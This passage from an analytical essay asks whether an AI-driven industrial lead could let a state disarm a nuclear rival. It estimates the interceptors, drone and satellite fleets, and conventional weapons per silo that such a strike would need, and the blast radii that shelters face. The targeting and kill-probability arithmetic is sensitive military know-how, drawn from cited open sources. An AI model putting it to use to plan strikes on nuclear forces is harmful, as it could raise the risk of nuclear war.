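If *P* is 100 a year, roughly THAAD's present output, and output doubles every year, building 12,000 interceptors would take log₂(1 + 0.69 × 120), or a little over six years. The table rounds results to whole years. It uses the totals from the leakage calculations, plus a total of about 3 million implied by the top of Shulman's range for Russia's intercontinental missiles.

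| Interceptors needed | Doubling every 3 years, as for the PAC-3 | Every 16 months, as for shells for Ukraine | Every 12 months, as in an automated economy | Every 8 months, as for wartime US fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400, for one surviving submarine's 18 warheads with decoys | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 12,000, for 1,000 warheads without decoys | 15 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 132,000, for 1,000 warheads with ten decoys each | 25 | 13 | 10 | 7 |
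| 3 million | 38 | 19 | 14 | 10 |

All of these times assume that output starts growing immediately, and present lead times could add two years. The times in the eight-month column are also too short for the larger totals, because wartime growth came from converting factories and could not have lasted seven years. But a state could start from a higher base. If it converted something like the PAC-3's 620 a year into interceptors good enough for the job, yearly doubling would bring it to 132,000 in about seven years instead of ten.

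Only the smallest total, for the few warheads left after a first strike, fits comfortably within the two to five years that Pimpale allows for preparing such a strike. Building enough interceptors to stop an intact arsenal of 1,000 warheads would take longer than most writers expect a lead to last, unless the leader's output doubled every few months. A shortage of motors would also slow a rival building more solid-fuelled missiles, but not one loading stored warheads onto missiles it already had.

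Price becomes a limit before the end of the longer programmes. With yearly doubling from 100, the state would make about 66,000 interceptors in the last year before reaching 132,000. At the $15 million that CSIS gives for a THAAD interceptor, these would cost about $1 trillion, close to the Pentagon's annual budget. The interceptors would also need launchers and radars. A THAAD battery has 48 interceptors, so 132,000 would fill 2,750 batteries, and the United States has only ever received 13 THAAD radars. Designers could attach more launchers to each radar, but each radar would then be a more valuable target, and losing one would disable a larger share of the defence.

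## Sensors in mass: finding submarines and mobile launchers

Interceptors would have far fewer missiles to stop if the attacker had already destroyed its rival's hidden weapons. The attacker knows where silos and airfields are, so it would have to search for submarines at sea and mobile launchers that have left their garrisons. Both survive only while the attacker doesn't know where to aim.

Aschenbrenner expects far better sensors to end this protection. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, reply that physics limits how far usable information, such as engine noise, can travel through churning seawater. Mass production offers a way around that limit, because short-range sensors can still find a submarine if a state spreads enough of them over the ocean.

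### Sweeping an ocean

Suppose an underwater drone detects any submarine within one kilometre on either side of its path. It sweeps a strip two kilometres wide, and at 9 kilometres an hour (about five knots) it covers 2 × 9 × 24 = 432 km² a day. To sweep an area *A* once a day, a state needs

*n* = *A* / (24*wv*)

drones, where *w* is the width of the strip in kilometres and *v* the speed in kilometres an hour. For 10 million km², roughly the area of Canada, that comes to about 23,000. It is a modest area to choose. American submarines can use tens of millions of square kilometres, according to Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*. He is a Brookings Institution researcher who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second strike for at least 20 years.

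The table shows how the fleet shrinks as range or speed improves. The ranges come from Stefanick and Pimpale.

| Strip width | Sensor that might achieve it | At 5 km/h | At 9 km/h | At 18 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 km | ordinary magnetic sensor, 300 m range | 139,000 | 77,000 | 39,000 |
| 2 km | good magnetic sensor, 1 km | 42,000 | 23,000 | 12,000 |
| 12 km | claimed superconducting magnetic sensor, 6 km | 6,900 | 3,900 | 1,900 |
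| 100 km | powerful active sonar, 50 km | 830 | 460 | 230 |

A magnetic sensor picks up the distortion that a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. The distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so extending the range from one kilometre to six requires a sensor 216 times as sensitive. A sensor that sensitive would also be much easier to fool with a decoy. Active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and listens for echoes, has a far longer range. But the system Pimpale describes tows a mile-long array, and other vessels can hear the pulses from much farther away than the sonar can detect them.

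Doubling a drone's speed also takes roughly eight times the power, so its battery would carry it only a quarter as far. Range is a problem even at low speed. The makers of Russia's Surrogat underwater drone claim it can travel 1,400 kilometres. If the nearest charging point were 500 kilometres away, such a drone would spend 1,000 kilometres of each charge travelling there and back and only 400 searching. The fleet of 23,000 would have to grow to about 81,000.

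The submarine is also moving. Drones sweeping in parallel lines would be sure to find a stationary submarine, but a moving one can enter water that a drone has just searched. If the fleet sweeps an area equal to the whole patrol zone in time *T*, the chance that it has found a particular submarine by time *t* is 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*). This chance is 63% after one sweep, 95% after three and 99% after about 4.6. To have a 99% chance of finding a given submarine within a day, the state would need 107,000 drones, or about 370,000 with the same commute.

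A state with a large industrial lead could build them. If it made 1,000 such drones in the first year and doubled its output annually, it would have 107,000 in less than seven years. So mass production can overcome the problem of the ocean's size, the first objection Winter-Levy raised when he spoke to 80,000 Hours.

### Why finding is not tracking

Detecting a submarine reveals only where it is at that moment. An hour later, a submarine moving at 9 km/h could be anywhere in an area of about 250 km². After a day, the area would be about 147,000 km², larger than Greece. The attacker therefore has to follow every submarine it finds until the strike.

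Nuclear submarines can travel at more than 35 kilometres an hour and keep going for months, so a battery-powered drone can't keep up with one that speeds away. Moving fast makes a submarine easier to detect, though. Chinese naval researchers, whose estimates Stefanick reproduces, calculated that a ship towing a long sonar array near Okinawa would detect a slow submarine at one to six kilometres and a fast one at up to 49. If a submarine sprinted away from one drone, several others might detect it, so a large fleet would have an advantage over a single pursuer.

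The drones would have to share what they heard, because passive sonar, which only listens, gives the direction of a sound but not its distance. Several drones could work out a position by comparing directions, but radio hardly travels through seawater, and a drone that signals with sound can give itself away. Winter-Levy mentions this limit on covert communication along with the drones' poor endurance. Seabed cables would carry more data, but they are easy to sabotage. Somebody cut the cables of a Norwegian undersea surveillance network in 2021.

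Instead of chasing submarines, the attacker could try to cover every point at once. Covering 10 million km² with sensors that have a one-kilometre range would take nearly 4 million of them, because their coverage would have to overlap slightly to leave no gaps. They would need to float in mid-water, since most of the deep seabed is several kilometres down. The number falls with the square of the range, to about 107,000 sensors at six kilometres and 4,300 at 30. Tripling the range would therefore help as much as making nine times as many sensors.

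More sensors also make more mistakes. Suppose each of the 23,000 drones checks for a submarine every ten minutes and wrongly reports one in 1 of every 10,000 checks. The fleet would report more than 300 false submarines a day, compared with perhaps a dozen real ones. Making the drones less sensitive would cut the false reports but miss more submarines.

With plenty of drones, a second one could check each report, and if its errors were independent of the first drone's, almost all the false alarms would disappear. But a wreck or a decoy that fooled the first drone would probably fool the second. Stefanick also cites theoretical work showing that tracking software loses its targets once false alarms become too dense, even with unlimited computing power. Better AI could use the data more fully, but it couldn't recover information that the sensors never collected.

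The rival can deliberately cause more false alarms. Surrogat's makers advertise that it can imitate a submarine and lure pursuers away. A simpler decoy could play a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Stefanick thinks this would work especially well in shallow water, which removes the high-frequency sounds that help a listener tell a recording from a real submarine.

### Hunting in defended water

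The United States tracked Soviet submarines well during parts of the Cold War. Soviet boats were noisy, and many had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the US Navy had laid listening devices on the seabed. American attack submarines also waited outside Soviet ports and followed the missile submarines out. A former commander of the Pacific Fleet recalled that in the 1980s the Navy "could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

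Following a submarine from port avoids the ocean search and would take dozens or hundreds of drones instead of tens of thousands. For this reason, Russia and China now keep their missile submarines close to home in defended waters called bastions, which are much smaller than the open ocean. By the same sweep formula, about 8,100 drones could cover the South China Sea in a day, and about 930 could cover the Yellow Sea.

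But the defender can also search for the intruders. Stefanick treats the two searches as competing random events. If the defender's sensors find intruders at rate *a* and the intruders find submarines at rate *b*, the chance that the defender succeeds first is *a*/(*a* + *b*). A defender with three times the intruders' detection rate would succeed first 75% of the time. The defender can use loud active sonar, recharge its drones near the coast and protect its ships with land-based aircraft and missiles. The missile submarine can also lead a pursuer past friendly sensors, a tactic known as delousing.

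Mass production would speed up both searches. An attacker would be more willing to lose drones than crewed submarines, so it might send drones despite the odds. But the losses would warn the rival, and Pimpale agrees that a rival would see drones following its missile submarines as a threat to its nuclear forces. Defending the submarines also takes ships away from other tasks. Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* (2018) says China must use substantial general-purpose forces to protect its missile submarines.

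China would have a harder search than the United States. American submarines patrol the open Atlantic and Pacific without escorts, and The Strategist's *China's deep difficulty* (2025) argues that no other country's submarines are nearly as quiet and reliable. American forces would have a smaller area to search but would face more opposition. Even so, a retired senior Navy intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the United States could not be highly certain of finding China's missile submarines when a crisis began.

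### Radar and lasers in orbit

Satellites could search open water without entering it. Pimpale considers two kinds, but he concedes in his shorter article that the search would also need underwater drones, because satellites would reveal submarines only temporarily.

Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along a satellite's path into a detailed image, by day or night and through cloud. It might detect a deep submarine's wake, though not the submarine itself. A moving hull stirs up turbulence and underwater waves that can spread to the surface and slightly change its texture. American and Soviet scientists began studying this in the 1970s, and radar images showed surface patterns that matched underwater currents and changes in depth.

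Radar may not be able to find a submarine on patrol. In a 2017 simulation, Chinese researchers identified the wake of a submerged body under suitable conditions. Detection became much less likely if the body moved slowly or went deeper, if the wind was strong, or if the radar's distance was large relative to its speed, as it tends to be for satellites. Missile submarines on patrol move slowly and can stay deep. Stefanick finds no public evidence that a satellite can detect them reliably without many false alarms. Classified results could be better, but adding satellites won't help if the wake doesn't reach the surface.

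Pimpale expects radar to threaten Russian and Chinese submarines more than American ones because many of their bastions are shallow. That seems right, although crowded seas such as the Yellow Sea are also full of ships' wakes. Russia or China could also jam the radar or send it false echoes.

Lidar uses laser pulses instead of radio waves. Blue-green light penetrates seawater, and a pulse that hits a submarine returns sooner than one that travels deeper. Slowing down wouldn't help the submarine avoid detection. Pimpale gives a depth limit of about 200 metres and says China is working on lidar that could reach 500 metres.

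The evidence here also comes from models, and it suggests the equipment would be enormous. In a simulation Stefanick cites, each laser pulse needs at least about one joule of light. A satellite in low orbit moves about seven kilometres a second, so firing three pulses for every ten metres it travels would take about 2,000 pulses a second and two kilowatts of laser light. A beam ten metres wide would sweep about 6,000 km² a day, so searching the 10 million km² even once a day would take some 1,650 beams overhead at all times. Satellites with evenly spread orbits would spend 98% of their time elsewhere, so the state would need around 84,000 beams in total, close to the number of interceptors in Pimpale's constellation.

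Clouds also block lidar, and they cover 50% to 80% of the Taiwan Strait on average. Pimpale replies that an attacker can wait for a clear day. If six submarines each had an independent 50% chance of clear sky, all six would be exposed on about one day in 64. Submarines in the same sea would share weather, which improves the attacker's odds, but the attacker would still have to keep following them after the clouds returned. Neither radar nor lidar works through sea ice, and Russian submarines often patrol beneath it.

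Pimpale's most speculative hope is a detector for neutrinos, particles that pour out of every reactor and pass through almost anything. Physicists recently detected reactor neutrinos with a device containing only three kilograms of material, but it was about 20 metres from a power station's core. At 20 kilometres the signal would be a million times weaker, and a submarine's smaller reactor would weaken it further. The idea needs a breakthrough in physics, which mass production can't provide.

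### Mobile launchers

Trucks are much easier to detect than submarines because radar works well through air. Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, so an attacker would have to search for them only if the rival had gone on alert and dispersed them.

Having many more satellites would make mobile launchers much easier to find. Pimpale says radar satellites now pass over a given region about every 30 minutes. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be up to 20 kilometres away by the next pass, which leaves an area of about 1,250 km² to search. With 30 times as many satellites, one would pass every minute and the area would shrink to 1.4 km², 900 times smaller. Launchers could also no longer wait in shelters and move between passes. The United States plans to build a constellation that could track moving vehicles, with the first satellite due to launch in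 2028, and Pimpale thinks building one does not require an AI lead.

The satellites also have to distinguish launchers from other trucks. If China had 5 million other heavy trucks and software mistook one in 10,000 of them for a launcher, it would flag 500 trucks by mistake, compared with about 130 real launchers for intercontinental missiles. Continuous coverage could avoid most of this problem, since the satellites could follow each launcher from the moment it left its garrison.

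The rival's best answer is to break that chain of observation. MacDonald, in *Hide and Seek*, an MIT doctoral thesis, examined the contest between remote sensing and hidden arsenals, and both Pimpale and Lalwani draw on his later work. The options include:

- Launchers can use mountain roads. Radar satellites look sideways, so steep slopes cast shadows. More satellites looking from different angles would remove most of these shadows, and cameras pointing straight down could cover the rest in clear daylight.
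- Metal mesh over a road blocks radar in the same way that the mesh in a microwave oven door blocks microwaves. Cameras can see through it, but not if the rival adds opaque fabric.
- Decoy launchers can drive in and out of the same tunnels. Ten for every real Chinese launcher would give the attacker 1,430 vehicles to follow or destroy.
- In a crisis, the rival could attack the satellites. A large constellation would survive losses better than a small one.

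Pimpale estimates that the rival could put such measures in place within a few months, much faster than the attacker could build its constellation. He says the attacker could develop its sensors in secret, perhaps by hiding radar equipment on communications satellites such as Starlink, and strike before the tunnels were ready, but he admits that the secret might not last. The plan would also fail if the rival built the tunnels as a precaution, and an openly announced American constellation gives China good reason to do so.

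Pimpale also expects the attacker to respond to tunnels. Satellites could use lasers to detect truck exhaust drifting through the mesh, which might force the rival to build sealed, ventilated tunnels or switch to electric vehicles. A cheap force that could hide anywhere would then become an expensive one confined to fixed shelters, like the shelter scheme for the MX missile that the United States abandoned in the 1980s. To disarm the rival, the attacker would still have to destroy all the tunnels or identify the ones in use, and Pimpale accepts that some launchers might survive.

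Recent wars offer limited evidence on how well mobile launchers can be hunted. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* reports that Israel's June 2025 campaign significantly reduced Iran's ability to launch ballistic missiles, and concludes that China's forces are more vulnerable than one would expect from their numbers. Yet Iran fired around 550 missiles in 12 days. Hunting launchers can therefore help greatly in a conventional war but fall far short of what a nuclear first strike requires. Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, also questions whether the U.S. Army's and Marines' conventional missile trucks could survive against China.

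### How much numbers can do

Extra sensors can sweep more ocean, pass over a road more often, replace sensors that the enemy destroys, and check doubtful reports. They can't strengthen a signal that is too weak to detect or see through a cloud, and they help little against a decoy that fools every sensor of the same type.

This difference matters because the attacker has to find nearly everything. If ten submarines are at sea and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of locating each, it would find all ten only about 90% of the time. Enough extra drones could raise the chance for each submarine to 99.9%, and the chance of finding all ten to about 99%.

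But common-mode failure can affect sensors as well as interceptors. If there is a 10% chance that the submarines can hide in a way the sensors can't overcome, such as by staying below the reach of lidar or using unusually good decoys, adding drones wouldn't reduce that chance, and all ten submarines could escape together. Ten American submarines with 80 to 100 warheads each would carry 800 to 1,000 warheads.

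Pimpale would rely on interceptors to stop the missiles from one undetected submarine, and adds that jamming might keep the launch order from reaching it. But if a countermeasure hid the whole fleet, the interceptors would face ten times as many missiles.

His larger reply to Winter-Levy and Lalwani is about speed. Most of the improvements he wants are in software for combining data from different sensors and steering drones, which AI should be good at developing. He estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead could build the whole surveillance system in two to four years, while a rival would need at least five to seven to bring new submarines into service. Stefanick's assumption that Russian, Chinese and American technology will advance roughly in parallel could fail if one side had a large AI lead.

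However, the rival could change patrol routes, go deeper, add noise and deploy decoys with the submarines it already has. The attacker would then have to find out whether its sensors still worked. It could practise against its own submarines, but Winter-Levy points out that no state can rehearse an attack on all of its rival's submarines.

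## Conventional strikes in mass: how many weapons per nuclear target

An attacker that has located a rival's nuclear weapons still has to destroy them. Pimpale's attacker would use accurate, low-yield nuclear warheads. Shulman imagined a disarming attack that killed few people, which probably means conventional (non-nuclear) weapons. These would spread no fallout, so leaders might be more willing to use them. They are also easier to mass-produce, because they need only ordinary explosives rather than plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

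### The target list

An attacker would have to destroy silos, mobile launchers, submarines and bombers. Russia has roughly 400 of these targets, mostly its 324 intercontinental missiles, fewer than half of which are in silos. China has about 600, including some 345 silos and 230 nuclear mobile launchers. China's total rises to nearly 800 if the attacker can't tell which DF-26 launchers are nuclear. The attacker would also want to hit command posts, warning radars and transmitters, which neither government lists publicly.

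In peacetime, nearly all of these targets are at known locations. One accurate weapon could destroy a truck, a parked aircraft or a docked submarine, and sometimes several at once. Silos are much harder to destroy, so they largely determine how many weapons the attacker needs.

### From miss distance to kill probability

Two distances determine whether a weapon destroys its target. The lethal radius (LR) is the greatest distance at which its explosion still does so. The circular error probable (CEP) is the median miss distance, so half of the weapons land closer than this and half land farther away. If the misses scatter evenly around the target, the chance that one weapon destroys it is

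*p* = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

When a weapon's lethal radius equals its CEP, *p* is 50%. Against a truck that an explosion 20 metres away would wreck, a weapon with a CEP of 5 metres succeeds more than 99.99% of the time, provided the truck is still there.

The formula for several interceptors fired at one warhead, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, also works for several weapons fired at one target. A 99% chance of destroying the target takes about 6.6 × (CEP/LR)² weapons, rounded up. Because the ratio is squared, halving the miss distance helps as much as building four times as many weapons. According to the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, an American defence think tank (CSBA 2015), destroying one target in Vietnam in 1970 took 30 fighter sorties and 176 unguided bombs. In Iraq in 1991, a single fighter with two laser-guided bombs could destroy one or two targets.

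Suppose a conventional weapon has to land within 3 metres of a silo to destroy the missile inside. The table shows how many weapons an attacker would need for 300 silos, a little fewer than China has in its new fields.

| CEP | Chance that one weapon succeeds | Weapons per silo for 99% | Weapons for 300 silos | Weapons for a 95% chance that no silo survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 94% | 2 | 600 | 1,200 |
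| 3 m | 50% | 7 | 2,100 | 3,900 |
| 5 m | 22% | 19 | 5,700 | 10,500 |
| 10 m | 6% | 74 | 22,200 | 42,000 |

A 99% chance of destroying each silo leaves three survivors on average across 300 silos, and the chance of destroying them all is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Seven weapons per silo give slightly more than 99%, which raises the chance of destroying them all to about 10%. Whether a few survivors matter depends on how many warheads each missile carries and how good the attacker's interceptors are.

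If misses are independent, firing more weapons at each silo makes up for them at low cost. With a CEP of 3 metres, firing 13 weapons at each silo instead of seven raises the chance of destroying every silo from 10% to 96%. CSBA's *Beyond Precision* (2023) prices the JASSM, an American air-launched cruise missile, at about $1.25 million. At that price, 3,900 missiles would cost $4.9 billion and 10,500 would cost about $13 billion. A great power could afford either number without an industrial explosion.

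Digging more silos wouldn't necessarily restore the rival's position. Pimpale puts the silo for an American interceptor at about $21 million. Seven cruise missiles cost less than half that, although 19 cost slightly more than the silo. China probably digs silos more cheaply, and it can leave some empty, which saves the price of a missile while the attacker spends as much on an empty silo as on a full one.

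### Can ordinary explosives destroy a silo?

The 3-metre lethal radius is only an illustration. Snyder (2024) tried to calculate the real one in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*. Analysts normally use blast pressure to judge whether a nuclear explosion would destroy a silo, but this method doesn't work for conventional explosives because their blast is much shorter. Snyder instead looked at how the explosion shakes the ground. A silo's missile hangs in a shock-absorbing system, and a strong enough jolt can throw the missile against the wall. He estimated how close a conventional weapon would have to explode underground to shake the silo as violently as a nuclear weapon that could destroy it.

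Snyder estimates a lethal radius of 5.6 metres for a JASSM and 8.9 metres for a Tomahawk, the US Navy's cruise missile, against the strongest silos he believes Russia and China have. The American government says its precision weapons have a CEP below 3 metres. At 3 metres, a single JASSM would succeed 92% of the time and a single Tomahawk more than 99%, compared with 89% for the 90-kiloton W76-1, one of the most common American nuclear warheads.

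On these figures, two JASSMs would have a 99% chance of destroying a silo, so an attacker would need 600 for 300 silos. Snyder also tried assumptions deliberately less favourable to conventional weapons, including a CEP of 4 metres. Each JASSM's chance of destroying a silo then fell to 59%, and the attacker would need six per silo, or 1,800 in total. He had little test data on ground motion, and the designs of real shock absorbers are secret, so the range is more credible than any single figure.

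Sanchez (2025), in *The Counter-Silo Capabilities of Conventional Prompt Strike Weapons*, reached a similar conclusion about hypersonic gliders, which a rocket boosts to more than five times the speed of sound. If American gliders achieve their design accuracy, they would be about as effective against silos as nuclear ballistic missiles. An MIT thesis, *Conventional Precision-Guided Hypersonic Weapons*, found that they might also be this effective with the accuracies already reported, but only if they attacked in a way that left them highly vulnerable to missile defences.

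Both of Snyder's calculations assume that the attacker knows exactly where the silo is and that no common-mode failure pushes every weapon off target in the same direction. In the illustrative case with a CEP and a lethal radius of 3 metres, if jamming or a faulty map shifted the whole attack 5 metres to one side, each weapon's chance of destroying its silo would drop from 50% to about 13%. Seven weapons would then destroy a silo only 61% of the time, and about 117 of the 300 silos would survive. American cruise missiles have other ways to navigate without GPS, such as comparing the ground below with stored images, but Snyder found no clear public evidence of how accurate they are when they do.

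The rival could also put cages or wires above a silo, which might make a weapon explode before it reaches the ground. Snyder thinks such barriers could work against conventional weapons and even weaken a nuclear blast, though they might obstruct the missile's launch. Repeated hits could clear them, which would again increase the number of weapons needed.

### The clock

The formulas don't account for when the weapons arrive. Pimpale estimates that a government needs at least 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a response, and Russia's silo missiles can launch within minutes of an order. The table gives approximate times for different weapons to travel 2,000 kilometres. The ballistic missile's time comes from Pimpale, and the glider's is based on the slowest speed usually called hypersonic.

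| Weapon | Time to travel 2,000 km |
|---|---|
| Long-range attack drone, such as Iran's Shahed | about 11 hours |
| Subsonic cruise missile, such as the Tomahawk | a little over 2 hours |
| Hypersonic glider | about 20 minutes or less |
| Submarine-launched ballistic missile on a low path | 10 minutes |

Mass production doesn't make cruise missiles faster, so an attack with them can succeed only if the rival doesn't notice it or doesn't respond to it. Planners can stagger launches from different distances so that the missiles arrive together, but the attacker would still need many launchers in position at once. A B-1 bomber can carry 24 JASSMs, so 2,100 missiles would fill 88 B-1s, about twice as many as the United States has. A state with a large industrial lead could build more bombers or put missiles on cargo planes, but its rival would see them gathering.

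A larger attack is also harder to hide. Suppose each cruise missile has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance that somebody spots it an hour before impact. The chance that nobody spots any of them is about 12% for 2,100 missiles and 0.3% for 5,700. One sighting might not convince a government that its silos are under attack, but extra missiles always add to the evidence. Snyder thinks a small attack at the right time of day would probably go undetected, but leaves open whether a large one would.

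Faster weapons, such as gliders and ballistic missiles, leave little time to react, but satellites can see the exhaust of the large rockets that launch them. The rival can't tell what the rockets are carrying, so it could mistake a conventional attack meant to avoid nuclear war for a nuclear one. According to an article published by U.S. Space Command, nuclear states have not put conventional warheads on intercontinental missiles because a rival seeing the launch would have to assume the warheads were nuclear. The Congressional Research Service's *Conventional Prompt Global Strike and Long-Range Ballistic Missiles* (2019) reports that critics of American plans to strike anywhere in the world within an hour have raised similar fears about crises.

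### Getting through air defences

Air defences raise the number of weapons needed. If only 70% of weapons reach their silos, a weapon with a 50% chance of success on arrival has a 35% chance overall, and the attacker needs 11 per silo instead of seven. If 30% get through, the attacker needs 29 per silo, or 8,700 for 300 silos. CSBA warns that planners can no longer expect to use only one or two weapons against each defended target.

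Mass production helps most against air defences, because batteries run out of interceptors while factories can keep making missiles and decoys. Snyder also doubts that Russian air defences could reliably detect the JASSM. But exhausting or destroying air defences takes time, and an attacker that spends several days on it gives up surprise. By then, the rival's mobile launchers and submarines will probably have left their bases.

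Cheap interceptor drones can catch a slow drone like the Shahed but not a cruise missile, so the rival could defend against mass-produced drones by mass-producing interceptors. Small drones also carry only a few kilograms of explosive, while a silo's cover is built to withstand a nearby nuclear explosion. Their lethal radius in the formula is therefore effectively zero, which makes *p* zero however many the attacker sends. Swarms might still delay a launch by damaging antennas and power lines or keeping repair crews away, but they would not destroy the missile.

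### Destroying silos over several days

Snyder proposes another way around the time limit, which is to hit silos gradually. He thinks attacks on silos are most likely during a conventional war that has already been going on for some time. By then the attacker would have destroyed the rival's long-range radars, and cruise missiles would have been crossing the rival's territory for days on their way to other targets. He suggests that some leaders might not respond with nuclear weapons, especially if nobody had died in the attacks.

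A gradual campaign would need far fewer weapons, because the attacker could check each silo before firing at it again. If each weapon had a 50% chance of destroying its silo, the attacker would need an average of two per silo, or 600 for 300 silos instead of 2,100. The attacker would have to recognise a destroyed silo from above, which may be difficult if the only damage is a broken missile underground.

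The weakness of striking in rounds is that the rival could launch its remaining missiles at any stage. It would have about 150 silo missiles left after the first round and about 75 after the second. Russia's published doctrine lists attacks on sites that its nuclear response depends on as possible grounds for using nuclear weapons. Leaders might hold back, as Snyder says, but an attacker would be risking its cities on the guess that they would.

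### The attack on Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian airfields, one of them in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Its agents had smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in trucks and launched them near the bases. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, including about a third of Russia's cruise missile carriers. American officials estimated that it hit around 20 and destroyed about ten, not all of them long-range bombers. If the American estimate is right, Ukraine used about 12 drones for each aircraft it destroyed.

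The attack showed that cheap conventional weapons can destroy parts of a nuclear force, and that a slow drone can arrive quickly if it starts close enough. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which gives some support to Snyder's idea that a government may tolerate conventional attacks on its nuclear forces. But Ukraine hadn't come close to disarming Russia, which still had most of its bombers and all its silos, mobile launchers and submarines. A government about to lose its entire nuclear force might respond differently.

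Production had very little to do with the result, since Ukraine was making thousands of drones a day and used 117. The difficult part was getting them across Russia unnoticed, which took about a year and a half of preparation. A state with a thousand times as many drones would still have to smuggle them in. The aircraft were also parked in the open, and Russia can make them harder to hit by building shelters or moving them more often.

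### Fordow

Three weeks later the United States attacked Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that lies under some 80 metres of rock. Seven B-2 stealth bombers flew from Missouri and dropped 14 of the largest American penetrating bombs, each weighing about 13 tonnes. Twelve hit Fordow and two hit another enrichment plant at Natanz. The attack on Fordow tested a limit of conventional weapons described two decades earlier in *Counterforce Revisited*, an article in *International Security*. The article argued that conventional weapons can destroy most of the targets that nuclear weapons can, except moderately deep ones whose location the attacker knows precisely.

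The bombs hit where the pilots aimed them, and several struck the same points in succession to dig deeper. How much damage they did is less clear. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that they had delayed Iran's programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. Inspectors could not establish what happened to Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. Even after a successful strike on a well-studied site, the attacker couldn't be sure what it had destroyed.

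Fordow is a poor model for an attack on silos. It was a single site that couldn't shoot back, and Israel had spent more than a week destroying Iran's air defences. Silos are much shallower, so an attacker wouldn't need such huge bombs. If it did need them, the whole American fleet of 19 B-2s, carrying two each, could deliver only 38 at a time and would have to make eight trips to drop one on each of 300 silos.

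### Lieber and Press, and their critics

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the best-known case that silos no longer protect missiles. Their Belfer Center summary, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, puts an American submarine-launched warhead's chance of destroying a hardened silo at about 9% in 1985 and about 90% now. For 99% confidence of destroying a silo, the formula above gives 49 warheads in 1985 and two now.

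*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) is mainly about nuclear warheads. It argues that conventional weapons can replace them only "in some cases", though greater accuracy helps both kinds, and that better sensors are making submarines and mobile launchers easier to find. It concludes that the United States should improve its ability to destroy other countries' nuclear forces and avoid cutting its own, because a smaller arsenal gives an attacker fewer targets.

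Lieber and Press had been making versions of this argument for more than ten years, as Ludvik (2017) points out in *Article Review 88*. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas challenged their article in the journal that had published it, in *New Era or New Error?* (2019). Snyder's later work on cruise missiles supports Lieber and Press on accuracy, but it also gives a reason to distrust conclusions drawn from kill probabilities. In 1976 Paul Nitze used the same kind of formula to warn that a Soviet first strike could soon destroy America's land-based missiles. The formula was sound, but other analysts found that he had left out important factors, and later evidence showed that American officials had exaggerated how good Soviet missiles were.

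The sceptics' argument is stronger for the rest of the arsenal than for silos. Snyder notes that even if American silos had been as vulnerable as Nitze feared, the whole arsenal would not have been, because the United States also had submarines and bombers. A state that could destroy every Chinese silo would still have to destroy China's truck-mounted missiles and submarines in the same hour. CSBA found that modern air campaigns often use large numbers of weapons against mobile targets without achieving the intended results.

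Dan Plesch and Manuel Galileo of SOAS University of London go further than Lieber and Press, claiming that the United States and its allies could eliminate Russia's and China's nuclear capabilities with conventional weapons alone, according to Straight Arrow News' *US could eliminate Russia and China’s nuclear capabilities in 2 hours*. In his slides, Plesch (2024) judges Russian and Chinese naval and air forces vulnerable overall and says that ships and aircraft could track the submarines. Plesch has campaigned against nuclear weapons since the 1970s, while Lieber and Press want the United States to have more ability to destroy them, so both sides have a reason to stress how vulnerable the weapons are.

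A cruise missile takes about two hours to fly 2,000 kilometres. Pimpale's minimum time for deciding on retaliation is 15 minutes, so the claim requires Russia and China either to fail to detect the attack or to delay their response. Russia takes the threat seriously and has insisted since 2011 that any new arms control treaty cover American long-range conventional weapons. Sanchez pointed out in 2025 that Washington did not count gliders under New START's limits, which have since expired.

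## Blast shelters and dispersed industry: surviving the warheads that land

If a few warheads survive a first strike and get past the interceptors, the leading state could still protect its people with shelters and its economy with spare factories. The 2023 online commenter thought robots could build both. Shelters have a big advantage over interceptors because decoys don't make a shelter less effective.

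### What kills, and how far away

The United States tested shelters against real nuclear explosions in the 1950s, and against very large conventional ones after that. Chester and Zimmerman (1986), in *Civil Defense Shelters*, reviewed the results for the American government and concluded that engineers understood the subject well. A nuclear explosion kills in four main ways:

- **Blast** is a wave of compressed air. Engineers measure it by overpressure, the pressure above normal, in pounds per square inch (psi). At 5 psi the wind reaches 160 miles an hour and ordinary houses collapse.
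- **Heat** carries about a third of the energy. A one-megaton weapon, equal to a million tons of TNT, can start fires 10 to 13 kilometres away if it explodes in the air.
- **Prompt radiation** consists of neutrons and gamma rays from the first minute. Air absorbs it, so it matters mostly close in, and more for smaller weapons.
- **Fallout** is radioactive soil that an explosion near the ground sucks up and drops downwind, mostly within a day.

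A few feet of earth stop most of the radiation and heat, so blast usually determines who survives in a shelter. For an explosion at ground level, the overpressure *p* in psi is roughly

*p* = 93*W*/*R*³ + 32√(*W*/*R*³)

where *W* is the yield in megatons and *R* the distance in kilometres. The pressure depends only on *W*/*R*³, so the distance at which a given pressure occurs grows with the cube root of the yield. A weapon with ten times the yield reaches only 2.15 times as far and covers about 4.6 times the area. The table counts blast alone.

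| Shelter withstands | Lethal radius, 1 megaton | Lethal area, 1 megaton | Lethal radius, 100 kilotons | Lethal area, 100 kilotons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 psi (an ordinary house) | 4.2 km | 55 km² | 1.9 km | 12 km² |
| 15 psi | 2.4 km | 19 km² | 1.1 km | 4 km² |
| 50 psi | 1.4 km | 6.5 km² | 0.7 km | 1.4 km² |
| 100 psi | 1.1 km | 3.7 km² | 0.5 km | 0.8 km² |

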